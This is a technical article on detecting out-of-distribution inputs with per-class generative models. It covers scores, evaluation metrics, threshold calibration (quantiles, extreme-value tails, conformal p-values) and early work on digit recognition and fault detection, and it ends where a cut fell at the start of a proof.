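# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with one generative model per class and thresholds set on in-distribution data

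## The detection problem and how detectors are scored

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that belong to none of those classes, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. For example, a classifier trained on images of handwritten digits that can only output 0 to 9 will label the letter A as a digit.

A neural-network classifier computes one number per class and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability usually serves as the classifier's confidence. A classifier trained on digits often has high confidence on letters too, so a check for low confidence would miss many of them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection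 of handwritten digits, and reached a test error of 0.51%. Its confidence averaged 99% on digits and 82% on handwritten letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained an earlier and simpler digit network for *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Its confidence averaged 92% on characters from printed typefaces and 91% on random noise.

One family of detectors uses a separate generative model for each class to describe what inputs of that class look like. The detector assigns each test input to the class whose model fits it best, but rejects the input if that fit is poor compared with the fit of known examples.

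### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and so belongs to a known class. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from anywhere else. Most research concerns OOD inputs that belong to no known class, which are called "outsiders" here.

An input can differ from the training data by belonging to a new class, which is called semantic shift, or by showing a known class with a changed appearance, which is called covariate shift. A photograph of a house number is a covariate shift from MNIST because it shows a digit but looks nothing like MNIST's pen strokes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, argue that a detector should not reject such inputs, since a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier ought to recognise it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*,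 a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), takes the same position for most tasks but makes an exception for high-risk ones such as medical image classification, where a cautious system should answer only on inputs just like its training data.

The definition of OOD affects how a detector is scored. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as OOD when its probability density under the training distribution falls below a cut-off. A badly smudged 7 could be OOD by that definition. If OOD is defined by class membership instead, the same 7 is in-distribution and rejecting it counts as an error.

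Inputs from outside the known classes are called near-OOD if they closely resemble those classes and far-OOD if they don't. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduces a benchmark around MNIST that includes both kinds, along with house numbers and scanned postal digits, which are known classes with a changed appearance. The near-OOD inputs are typeface letters and small pictures of clothing, which share MNIST's background style, and the far-OOD inputs are textures, objects and outdoor scenes. The average confidence of Hein and colleagues' digit network was roughly in line with these categories, at 0.82 on letters, 0.65 on clothing and 0.49 on greyscale photographs.

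The boundary between near and far is loose, though. In *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD means a new class without a change of appearance, and far-OOD means both changes together. For ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found it too ambiguous to sort OOD images by meaning, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors performed on them. The "near" label in their results therefore partly reflects how hard the images were for the detectors of 2023.

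### Modelling the label or modelling the input

An ordinary classifier models p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. A class model describes p(x | y), the probability (for images, the probability density) of input x among members of class y. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σₖ p(x | k) p(k)

Here p(y) is how common class y is, and the sum runs over all known classes. If the classes are equally common, the class with the highest p(y | x) also has the highest p(x | y), so a set of class models can both classify inputs and detect out-of-distribution ones.

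Dividing by p(x) hides outsiders. Suppose there are two equally common classes, 4 and 9. For a well-formed 4, the class models return densities of 0.099 and 0.001, so p(4 | x) = 0.099 / 0.100 = 0.99. For a letter A, they return 0.0000099 and 0.0000001. Both densities are ten thousand times lower, yet p(4 | x) is still 0.99 because it depends only on the ratio between them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, explain the same failure geometrically. Confidence tends to grow with distance from the boundary between classes, and an out-of-distribution input can be far from both that boundary and all the training data. Hein and colleagues proved a more precise version for networks built from ReLUs, the common piecewise-linear units. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem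 does not apply directly to images because pixel values have an upper limit.

A model of p(x | y) measures how well an input x fits class y in absolute terms. But a real model, fitted to finite data, sometimes does not give out-of-distribution inputs a low density.

Several kinds of generative model can play the part of class model:

- A Gaussian summarises a class by its mean and covariance, which records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. The density falls as an input moves away from the mean, and the Mahalanobis distance measures that movement relative to the spread of the class. Practitioners often fit Gaussians to features, the internal representation that a trained network (the encoder) computes from an input, because raw pixels rarely follow such a simple shape.
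- An autoencoder is a pair of networks: one compresses the input into a short code and the other rebuilds the input from it. The reconstruction error measures the fit. A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each input to a distribution over codes and keeps these distributions close to a fixed one, which makes it possible to generate new examples and to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the density that the model gives an input).
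- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random vectors into images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. It supplies no likelihood. One can instead search for the generated image closest to the test input and use the remaining distance.
- A normalizing flow transforms the data into a simple distribution through a chain of invertible steps. Because each step has a known effect on volume, the model yields an exact density for every input.
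- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples that have had noise added in varying amounts. It generates by starting from pure noise and cleaning it step by step. Its denoising error on a test input, or a likelihood estimate derived from it, can measure the fit.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A detector gives each input an OOD score, which is higher for inputs that look less familiar. With one generative model per class, the score might be the input's negative log-likelihood under the class model that fits it best. The detector rejects the input when the score exceeds a threshold. Many papers reverse the sign so that familiar inputs score higher, but the two conventions are equivalent.

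Practitioners normally choose the threshold using a calibration set of in-distribution examples held out from training. The examples are held out because a model tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training examples would be too strict. According to Hofmann and colleagues, evaluations usually use the threshold that accepts 95% of the held-out examples.

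A detector can then make two kinds of error. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it rejects, and the miss rate is the share of outsiders that it accepts. Suppose a digit detector receives 100 digits and 100 letters:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (in-distribution) | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Letters (outsiders) | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The false alarm rate is 5/100, or 5%, and the miss rate is 30/100, or 30%. Lowering the threshold makes the detector stricter. It might then reject 10 digits and accept only 20 letters, giving more false alarms but fewer misses.

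The share of rejections that are correct depends on how common outsiders are, even though neither rate does. If 10,000 inputs include 100 letters, the detector in the table raises 495 false alarms and catches 70 letters, so only about one rejection in eight is correct.

### Summary measures

FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the table it is 30%. The term has two meanings in the literature because authors disagree about which inputs are the positives. *DAVIS* (2026) uses the definition above. *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes FPR95 as the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, which is the false alarm rate when 95% of out-of-distribution inputs are detected. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) had already pointed out this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC &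 co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. Because of it, FPR95 figures from different papers are not always comparable.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outsiders caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen outsider scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counting half. Suppose three in-distribution digits score 1, 2 and 4, and three outsider letters score 3, 5 and 6. The letter scores higher in eight of the nine digit-letter pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

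By AUROC, plain confidence does better than its high averages on out-of-distribution inputs suggest. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 85% on typeface characters, since confidence was usually a little lower on those than on digits. Hein and colleagues obtained 88.3% on handwritten letters, but the FPR95 was 37%, so more than a third of the letters were accepted as in-distribution.

Neither measure depends on whether the classifier names the right digit. Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, accounts for this with a measure called risk, the error rate among accepted inputs. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts. In the table above, the system accepts 125 of 200 inputs, so coverage is 62.5%. If it misclassifies 2 of the 95 accepted digits, its errors are those 2 plus the 30 accepted letters, and the risk is 32/125, or 25.6%.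 A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold varies. With a useful score, risk should fall towards zero as the threshold becomes stricter.

Wang and colleagues mixed the MNIST test digits with 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from 50 alphabets, after removing characters that looked like digits. They counted every answer on an Omniglot character as an error. On digits alone, their standard network could answer about 90% of inputs without a mistake. On the mixture, it gave the maximum possible confidence to 5,644 images, 343 of which were Omniglot characters, so the risk was at least 6.1% at every confidence threshold.

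### Why the threshold is hard to choose

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged but makes any threshold fixed beforehand useless. A high AUROC shows that good thresholds exist but doesn't give their values. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate this with simulated detectors that all have a perfect AUROC. One leaves a wide gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, so many thresholds work, while another leaves almost no gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold produces many errors.

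They then tested two real detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ODIN adjusts the confidence of an ordinary classifier, and SNGP adds a distance-sensitive output layer. Neither uses a generative model for each class, but the threshold problem is the same. They compared two rules for setting the threshold. The first accepted 95% of in-distribution images. The second used CIFAR-100, a similar set with different classes, as stand-in outsiders and chose the threshold where false alarms and misses were equal. The final test used outsiders from Tiny ImageNet (objects), LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers).

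| Detector and threshold rule | False alarms | Missed: Tiny ImageNet | Missed: LSUN | Missed: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, accept 95% of ID | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, stand-in outsiders | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, accept 95% of ID | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, stand-in outsiders | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With one fixed threshold, ODIN missed about 4% of one kind of out-of-distribution input and half of another. No one could have predicted this difference from the in-distribution data. Some benchmarks can obscure it because they use a separate threshold for each set of out-of-distribution inputs, which no deployed system can do.

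In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) restate the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the score with the best trade-off between the two types of error is the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), the density of x among out-of-distribution inputs divided by its density among in-distribution inputs. A detector trained only on in-distribution data can estimate the denominator at best. Ranking inputs by low p_id(x) alone amounts to assuming that p_ood(x) is the same everywhere.

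Even with the ideal score, the best threshold depends on how common outsiders are and how serious each type of error is. Let π be the share of outsiders among incoming inputs, and let a and b be the losses from a false alarm and a miss. The detector minimizes expected loss by rejecting inputs whose ratio exceeds a(1 − π) / (bπ). Choosing a and b is a matter of judgement, but π is usually unknown before deployment and may change afterwards.

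In-distribution data can still control the false alarm rate, though the guarantees depend on how the calibration works. Sample outsiders give some information about misses, but Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-world Machine Learning* that no sample can cover every kind of outsider. Using the stand-in outsiders in the table reduced misses, but it also roughly quadrupled ODIN's false alarms, and 17% of the house numbers still went undetected.

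## How a set of class models flags an unfamiliar input

A detector built from class models computes one number per class for each input. These numbers determine both the class it assigns and whether it rejects the input. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Sort the training examples by class and fit one generative model to each of the K classes.
2. Choose a threshold τ from the scores of held-out in-distribution examples.
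3. For a test input x, compute an OOD score oₖ(x) under each class model k. A low score means a good fit.
4. Find the closest class, k̂ = argminₖ oₖ(x), and keep its score, o(x) = minₖ oₖ(x).
5. If o(x) > τ, reject the input. Otherwise, output k̂.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most modern detectors end by comparing a score with a threshold. The detectors differ in where the score comes from.

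Some versions give each class its own threshold τₖ. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can withhold a prediction, describes a rule that scores an input by its distance to nearby training examples and sets each class's threshold at the largest such distance found in that class. The survey also describes fitting a one-class support vector machine to each class, an idea it traces to 2014. Each machine draws a boundary around the examples of its class and, though not a generative model, can replace one in the procedure.

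### Absolute fit and relative fit

A small example shows what the comparison with τ adds. Suppose each input is a single number. Members of class A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). Members of class B follow N(6, 1), and the two classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives

log [p(B | x) / p(A | x)] = x²/2 − (x − 6)²/2 = 6x − 18

Logistic regression, a simple discriminative classifier, converts a straight line into a probability. The line keeps rising as x grows, so confidence in B does too, even when x is far from every known example of B.

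The table compares two checks. The confidence check accepts an input if the more likely class has a probability of at least 0.95. The class-model check accepts an input if it is within 1.96 standard deviations of the closest class mean, a range that covers 95% of a class's members.

| Input | Probability of the likelier class | Distance to the closest mean | Confidence check | Class-model check |
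|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.5 | 0.9999 (A) | 1.5 | Accept | Accept |
| x = 3 | 0.5 (tie) | 3 | Reject | Reject |
| x = 14 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²⁹ (B) | 8 | Accept | Reject |

The input 14 lies eight standard deviations from B's mean, and a member of B has about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of lying that far out. It still gets higher confidence than 1.5, an ordinary member of A, so no confidence threshold can reject 14 and accept 1.5.

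One can also change the confidence formula so that it takes absolute fit into account. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained one VAE per digit and added a small constant η to every class's likelihood:

p(k | x) = [exp(αℓₖ(x)) + η] / Σⱼ [exp(αℓⱼ(x)) + η]

Here ℓₖ(x) is the estimated log-likelihood under class k, and α is a scale factor learned from data. When every likelihood is far below η, η outweighs them and the class probabilities become nearly equal. With α = 1 and η = 10⁻⁶ in the example above, confidence stays at 0.9999 for x = 1.5 and falls to 0.5 for x = 14. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 0.9. They also tried the formula on standard networks and found no improvement on unrecognisable images, plausibly because a standard network's raw outputs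 can be large for any input.

The class-model check can miss ambiguous inputs. If the classes were N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the input x = 1 would lie one standard deviation from both means. The detector would accept it, although it would fit both classes equally well. A system that should also decline ambiguous inputs needs an additional confidence check or a combined formula like the one with η.

### Formulas for the fit

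The procedure works with any score that is low for members of a class and high for other inputs. The most direct choice is the negative log-likelihood,

oₖ(x) = −log p(x | k)

A Gaussian or a normalizing flow gives this value exactly. A VAE gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

ℓₖ(x) = E[log pₖ(x | z)] − KL(qₖ(z | x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x | k)

Here qₖ(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes z, and E is the average over codes drawn from it. The first term measures how well those codes reproduce the input. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far qₖ(z | x) departs from the fixed distribution p(z), which penalises codes that are unusual under p(z). The OOD score is −ℓₖ(x). Because ℓₖ(x) is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, this score overstates the misfit by an amount that can differ between classes.

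Schott and colleagues used the encoder only during training. An encoder is itself a neural network, so an attacker can mislead it with small changes to the image. At test time they searched for the best code directly. With Gaussian pixel noise of variance σ² and a code distribution of fixed width, their score becomes, up to a constant,

oₖ(x) = min over z of [ ‖x − Gₖ(z)‖² / (2σ²) + ‖z‖² / 2 ]

where Gₖ(z) is the image that the decoder for class k produces from code z. An input therefore scores well if the class model can produce something close to it from an ordinary code. To avoid poor local solutions, they tried 8,000 random codes per class and improved the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

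Wang and colleagues used a similar search in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, but without the penalty on unusual codes. This makes it possible to use a GAN. For each class, they looked for the code whose image was most similar to the input:

zₖ* = argmax over z of s(x, Gₖ(z))

They defined the similarity s as negative Euclidean distance, so the OOD score oₖ(x) = −s(x, Gₖ(zₖ*)) is the distance between the input and the closest image the search found for class k. They began with random codes and refined the best one with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. With a VAE, they could use the encoder's output instead, which gave better classification accuracy. Stopping the search too early leaves the distance too large, which can make a familiar input look unfamiliar. On their mixture of digits and Omniglot characters, this score separated the two better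 than ordinary confidence did.

An ordinary autoencoder needs no search. Its score is the reconstruction error,

oₖ(x) = ‖x − rₖ(x)‖²

where rₖ(x) is the output of the autoencoder for class k. The reasoning, which *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) sets out, is that the network has a narrow middle layer and learns to compress only the kind of data it trained on. It should therefore compress other data badly and rebuild them with large errors. This is an expectation about how training turns out, since nothing in the training objective asks for large errors on other inputs.

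For a Gaussian class model, the usual score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

oₖ(x) = (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

where f(x) is the vector of features and μₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance of class k. In one dimension it is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. *Distributed Machine Learning in Materials that Couple Sensing, Actuation, Computation and Communication* (2016) uses the formula with a single class, the normal state of a system, to flag novel measurements. Jaziri and colleagues credit the version with one mean per class, computed on a network's features, to work by Lee and others in 2018. Later variants change the features or the covariance estimate, or subtract the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together.

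A diffusion model that takes the class label as an extra input offers another measure. One adds noise ε of a known strength t to the input, which gives a noisy version x_t, and the network estimates the noise on the assumption that the input belongs to class k. The average error over many noise strengths is

eₖ(x) = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, k)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. The class with the smallest error is the closest.

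Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection*, used this error to identify the printer behind a copy detection pattern, a fine black-and-white pattern that is printed on a product and loses detail when copied. Each class was a genuine printer, and the out-of-distribution inputs were counterfeits. Their network also received the scanned print and had to recover the digital template from which the print was made.

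For the decision to accept or reject, they switched to a different score. They hid alternate squares of the template in a checkerboard pattern, let the model fill them in with the help of the scanned print, and measured the error on the hidden squares only. They then swapped the hidden and visible squares and averaged the two errors:

o(x) = ½ (error on squares hidden in pass 1 + error on squares hidden in pass 2)

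If the model were given the whole template, it could achieve a low error by copying it, whatever the print looked like. The masks force the model to rely on the print and the class label.

### The cost of adding classes

Each of these methods must evaluate all K classes, so its computation grows in proportion to K. The amount of computation per class varies greatly between methods.

| Measure of fit | Work done once per input | Work repeated for every class |
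|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood from a flow | None | One network pass |
| VAE bound or autoencoder error | None | One encoding and at least one decoding |
| Search for the best code | None | Many decodings, then gradient steps |
| Mahalanobis distance on features | One encoder pass | About d² multiplications for d features |
| Diffusion noise-prediction error | None | One network pass for each noise sample |

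For each input, Schott and colleagues' search over ten digit classes decodes 80,000 images and takes 500 gradient steps. With 1,000 classes, it would decode 8 million images and take 50,000 steps, though one could decode the random codes once and reuse the images for every input. With the Mahalanobis distance on 512 features, each extra class adds about 260,000 multiplications, which is very little compared with the encoder pass that all classes share.

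But the amount of computation a search takes doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Wang and colleagues contrast their method with nearest-neighbour classification, which also finds the best match to an input, but by comparing the input with every stored example.

In *Using generative models for handwritten digit recognition*, Revow, Williams and Hinton (1996) fitted a deformable model of each digit to every image, and speed was already the main drawback. One fit took about 1.1 seconds on their workstation, so fitting all ten models limited them to about 5.5 images a minute, roughly a hundredth of the speed of practical systems at the time. Fitting the models in parallel on six processors was 5.1 times faster. Some models were clearly failing after a few steps, so they also suggested abandoning those fits early. That would save time on the losing classes, but the winning class's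 fit must still run to the end because its score decides whether the detector rejects the input.

### How the scale of the scores affects the closest class

In the earlier example both classes had the same spread, so the same class was closer by every sensible measure. Now suppose a narrow class follows N(0, 1), a wide class has mean 6 and standard deviation 3, and the input is x = 2.5.

| Measure | Narrow class | Wide class | Closest class | Point where the closest class changes |
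|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance to the mean | 2.5 | 3.5 | Narrow | 3.0 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 2.5 | 1.17 | Wide | 1.5 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 4.04 | 2.70 | Wide | 2.0 |

If the detector picks the class by raw distance, it assigns the input 2.5 to the narrow class and rejects it, because 2.5 standard deviations is more than the limit of 1.96. If it picks the class by standardised distance, it assigns the same input to the wide class and accepts it. Raw distance causes this error for every input between 1.96 and 3, a range that contains about 7% of the wide class's members.

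The error comes from choosing the class with one score and testing it with another. When both steps use the same score and the same threshold, the smallest score is below τ exactly when at least one class's score is, so the detector cannot reject an input that any of its class models would accept. Atoki and colleagues use two scores, so their detector can make this error. They argue that the approach still works because a counterfeit keeps traces of the printer whose output the forger copied. The noise-prediction error therefore tends to identify the right family of printers, and the reprinting still raises the reconstruction error.

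Likelihood and standardised distance also disagree in places. For a Gaussian in d dimensions,

−log p(x | k) = ½ (squared Mahalanobis distance) + ½ log |Σₖ| + (d/2) log 2π

The term with the determinant |Σₖ| penalises wide classes, because they spread their probability over a larger volume. In the example it adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the wide class's score. An input at 1.8 is therefore closer to the wide class by standardised distance but has a higher likelihood under the narrow class.

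Because of the same term, a single likelihood threshold that accepts inputs up to 1.96 standard deviations from the narrow class's mean would accept them only up to 1.28 standard deviations from the wide class's mean. Treating the classes alike requires standardised scores or a separate threshold for each class.

Scores from neural networks have the same problem, but there is no formula to correct it. An autoencoder may rebuild a plain vertical 1 more accurately than an elaborate 8, so its typical error on genuine examples can differ between classes. Some models give only unnormalised probabilities, which are off by an unknown constant factor. Mayraz and Hinton (2002) trained one such model for each digit in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Hierarchical Products of Experts*. The factor can differ between models, so comparing their scores fairly requires estimating it. Revow and colleagues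 doubted that one weighting of the parts of their score would suit every digit, so they trained a small network to learn a separate weighting and offset for each.

### Separate models and shared models

Because the class models are trained separately, one can add a class by fitting one new model and leaving the others alone, although the threshold may need recalculating. The disadvantages are that each model learns only from its own class's examples, and that storage and training work grow with the number of classes. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that their design with one VAE per class would not scale efficiently to many classes or to more complex images. Atoki and colleagues similarly consider earlier generative methods for checking printed patterns impractical for a manufacturer with many sites and machines, because those methods needed a new model for each type of printer.

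A shared conditional model learns all the classes with one set of weights and takes the label as an input. It can use what it learns about strokes or textures in one class to model another. It still has to evaluate every label at test time, so it saves storage and training work but not much computation per input. Adding a class requires training the whole network further, which may make it worse at modeling the existing classes.

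Sharing also puts all the errors in the same units, which makes a common threshold more plausible but doesn't guarantee that one will work. In Atoki and colleagues' tests, genuine prints from one printer had more variable scores than those from the other, and more of them exceeded the common threshold.

Adding class models to an existing classifier takes less computation. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020; a different Wang from the one above) computes a new representation from the classifier's raw outputs and models it separately for each class. The system rejects an input when its class-conditional score falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The original classifier stays fixed, and the added part has few parameters. The class models can use only the information about the input that the classifier's outputs retain,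 so an unfamiliar input that produces the same outputs as a known class will be accepted.

### The best class or the sum over classes

Instead of the best fit, a detector can use p(x), the sum over all known classes in the denominator of Bayes' rule. This is called a mixture density. The two quantities are close, because a sum of K terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large:

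maxₖ p(k) p(x | k) ≤ p(x) ≤ K · maxₖ p(k) p(x | k)

On the log scale, the sum and its largest term differ by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Image log-likelihoods add up contributions from hundreds or thousands of pixels, so a gap of this size will seldom change a decision. The gap is largest when all the classes fit equally well, so the sum makes ambiguous inputs look slightly more familiar. In the example with means 0 and 6, the sum at x = 3 is twice the larger term, while at x = 14 the two are practically identical.

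The inequality includes the class frequencies p(k), but the score can leave them out. If they are included, a member of a rare class needs a better fit to avoid rejection. That makes sense for flagging unusual inputs of any kind, but less so for flagging unknown classes.

The choice matters more when the label comes from a separate classifier. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) compares two rules for catching adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. "Marginal detection" rejects an input if p(x) is low, and "logit detection" rejects it if the joint density of the input and its assigned label is low. Suppose a separate classifier labels a picture of a cat as a dog. The cat model may fit the picture well, so p(x) can be high, but the joint density with the label "dog" should be low, so only logit detection would reject the picture.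 If the label comes from the class models instead, the inequality above applies and the two rules are nearly equivalent.

### Early digit recognisers and density thresholds

The main elements of the procedure existed by the early 1990s. In *Adaptive Elastic Models for Hand-Printed Character Recognition* (1991), Hinton, Williams and Revow represented a digit as a smooth curve controlled by eight points. Each point had a preferred position and a penalty for moving away from it. The model generated an image by bending the curve and scattering ink along it. To recognise an image, the program fitted each digit's curve to the ink, added the bending penalty to the negative log-probability of the inked pixels, and chose the digit with the lowest total.

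The program also had a rule for rejecting an input if even the winning curve was badly deformed. In a test on 304 twos and 304 threes, it made 10 errors and rejected nothing. The test included no other characters, so it did not measure how well the rule would work on them.

Hinton, Revow and Dayan, in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models* (1994), replaced the curve with several simple linear models per digit, one for each style of writing, and again compared log-likelihoods. Revow and colleagues returned to curves in their 1996 system, which covered all ten digits and misclassified 1.5% of well-separated digits when it had to classify every one. One reason they gave for using generative models was the danger of confident answers on images that look nothing like a character. They also noted that a representative sample of such images is hard to collect.

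Yet their final rejection rule moved back towards relative fit. They subtracted the best model's data-fit score from the scores of all ten, converted the results and some other measurements into probabilities, and rejected the image if the largest probability was too low. After the subtraction, an image that every curve fitted equally badly had the same data-fit scores as one that every curve fitted equally well. The two images could then differ only in the other measurements, such as the penalty for bending the curves.

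Statisticians and engineers developed the density threshold, which flags an input when its log-likelihood under a model falls below a set limit. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Christopher Bishop with first proposing to detect out-of-distribution inputs this way with generative models. Bishop's paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), tested a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines, to tell when a neural network's output was unreliable. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues disputed Bishop's assumption that in-distribution inputs lie where the density is high.

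Others used such a threshold before Bishop. Smyth and Mellstrom, in *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (1992), built a density-based classifier for NASA that could reject faults absent from its training data. Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993), cites work from 1977 and 1993 that set thresholds on the densities of known classes.

Smyth considered such thresholds hard to set directly and proposed modelling the unknown class instead. Smyth applied this to a 34-metre antenna for tracking spacecraft, which had one normal state and three known faults. An ordinary neural network told these four states apart, while a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to all the training data without labels, measured how familiar the readings were. Smyth then assumed that readings from unknown faults were spread evenly over a bounded range and used Bayes' rule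 to find the probability that a reading came from such a fault. During a trial, the system assigned about two minutes of readings to the unknown state, and a later inspection found real disturbances in the signal. A version without the mixture attributed the same readings to a known fault. The mixture alone detected unknown states about as well as the combined system but was much worse at telling the known states apart.

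Assuming a constant density for unknown faults amounts to setting a density threshold. If that density is c and unknown faults make up a share π of all readings, a reading is more likely to come from an unknown fault than from a known state when its density under the known states is below cπ / (1 − π). Smyth recognised this and described the assumed density as a way to determine the threshold automatically. Someone still had to choose c and π, however, and Smyth called choosing a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed".

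## Theory: what a threshold set on in-distribution data guarantees

Smyth had to choose a density for faults that nobody had seen. One can avoid that choice by deciding what share of in-distribution inputs the detector may reject, then setting the threshold from calibration scores. A short proof shows that this bounds the false alarm rate, however badly the class models fit. No comparable proof exists for the miss rate without assumptions about the out-of-distribution inputs.

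### Four ways to set the threshold

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the OOD scores of n calibration examples, and let α be the false alarm rate the user will tolerate.

The simplest threshold is an empirical quantile, the score that a fraction 1 − α of the calibration scores do not exceed. With 1,000 scores and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. This rule assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but with a small sample it rejects too many in-distribution inputs. With 20 scores, the 95% quantile is the 19th smallest, and a new in-distribution score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%.

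In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) trained a normalizing flow with one Gaussian per ImageNet class and rejected images whose likelihood was unusually low or high. They estimated the false alarm rate as the share of training images, rather than held-out images, that fell in the rejected ranges. This estimate may be too low for new images.

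Another common rule sets the threshold at the mean of the calibration scores plus λ standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, λ = 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and λ = 3 gives 0.13%. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer right tail, λ = 3 gives 1.8%, about fourteen times as many. Cantelli's inequality limits the rate to at most 1/(1 + λ²), whatever the shape of the distribution. This limit is 10% for λ = 3, and guaranteeing at most 5% requires λ = 4.36. All these figures assume that the mean and standard deviation are known exactly.

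Extreme-value theory offers a model for the tail alone. For many distributions, the amount w by which a score exceeds a high level u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(s > u + w | s > u) ≈ (1 + ζw/μ)^(−1/ζ)

Here μ sets the scale and ζ the heaviness of the tail. If a share ρ of the scores exceeds u, the threshold for a smaller rate α is

τ = u + (μ/ζ) [(ρ/α)^ζ − 1]

This formula can extrapolate to rates too small to estimate by counting, but the threshold it gives depends heavily on ζ. For ρ = 0.05, α = 0.001 and μ = 1, the threshold is 3.9 above u when ζ is close to 0 and 5.9 above it when ζ = 0.2. A calibration set of 1,000 has about 50 scores in that tail, too few to tell the two values of ζ apart reliably.

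Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, applied this theory to an autoencoder whose decoder also receives a class label. They trained the decoder to rebuild an image well when given the correct label and badly when given a wrong one. They then fitted one Pareto tail to the large errors under correct labels and another to the small errors under wrong labels, which stood in for errors on outsiders. Their threshold minimizes

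(1 − π) P(correct-label error > τ) + π P(wrong-label error < τ)

where π is the share of outsiders that the user expects. The method therefore needs no outside examples, but it does need a guess at π and the assumption that a known image with a wrong label resembles an outsider. Oza and Patel also computed the errors on training images, which may make the correct-label errors too small.

A conformal p-value replaces the fitted distribution with a rank. For a test score s,

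p = (1 + #{i : sᵢ ≥ s}) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects the input if p ≤ α. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, it rejects when at most 4 calibration scores are at least as large as the test score, since (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. This means the test score must exceed the fifth-largest calibration score, so the conformal threshold is an empirical quantile with a correction for sample size.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an input receives when it scores higher than every calibration example. Rejecting any input therefore requires at least 19 calibration examples at α = 0.05, 99 at α = 0.01, and 999 at α = 0.001.

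### Why the false alarm rate is bounded

The proof requires the calibration scores and the test score to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition if the scoring function was fixed beforehand.

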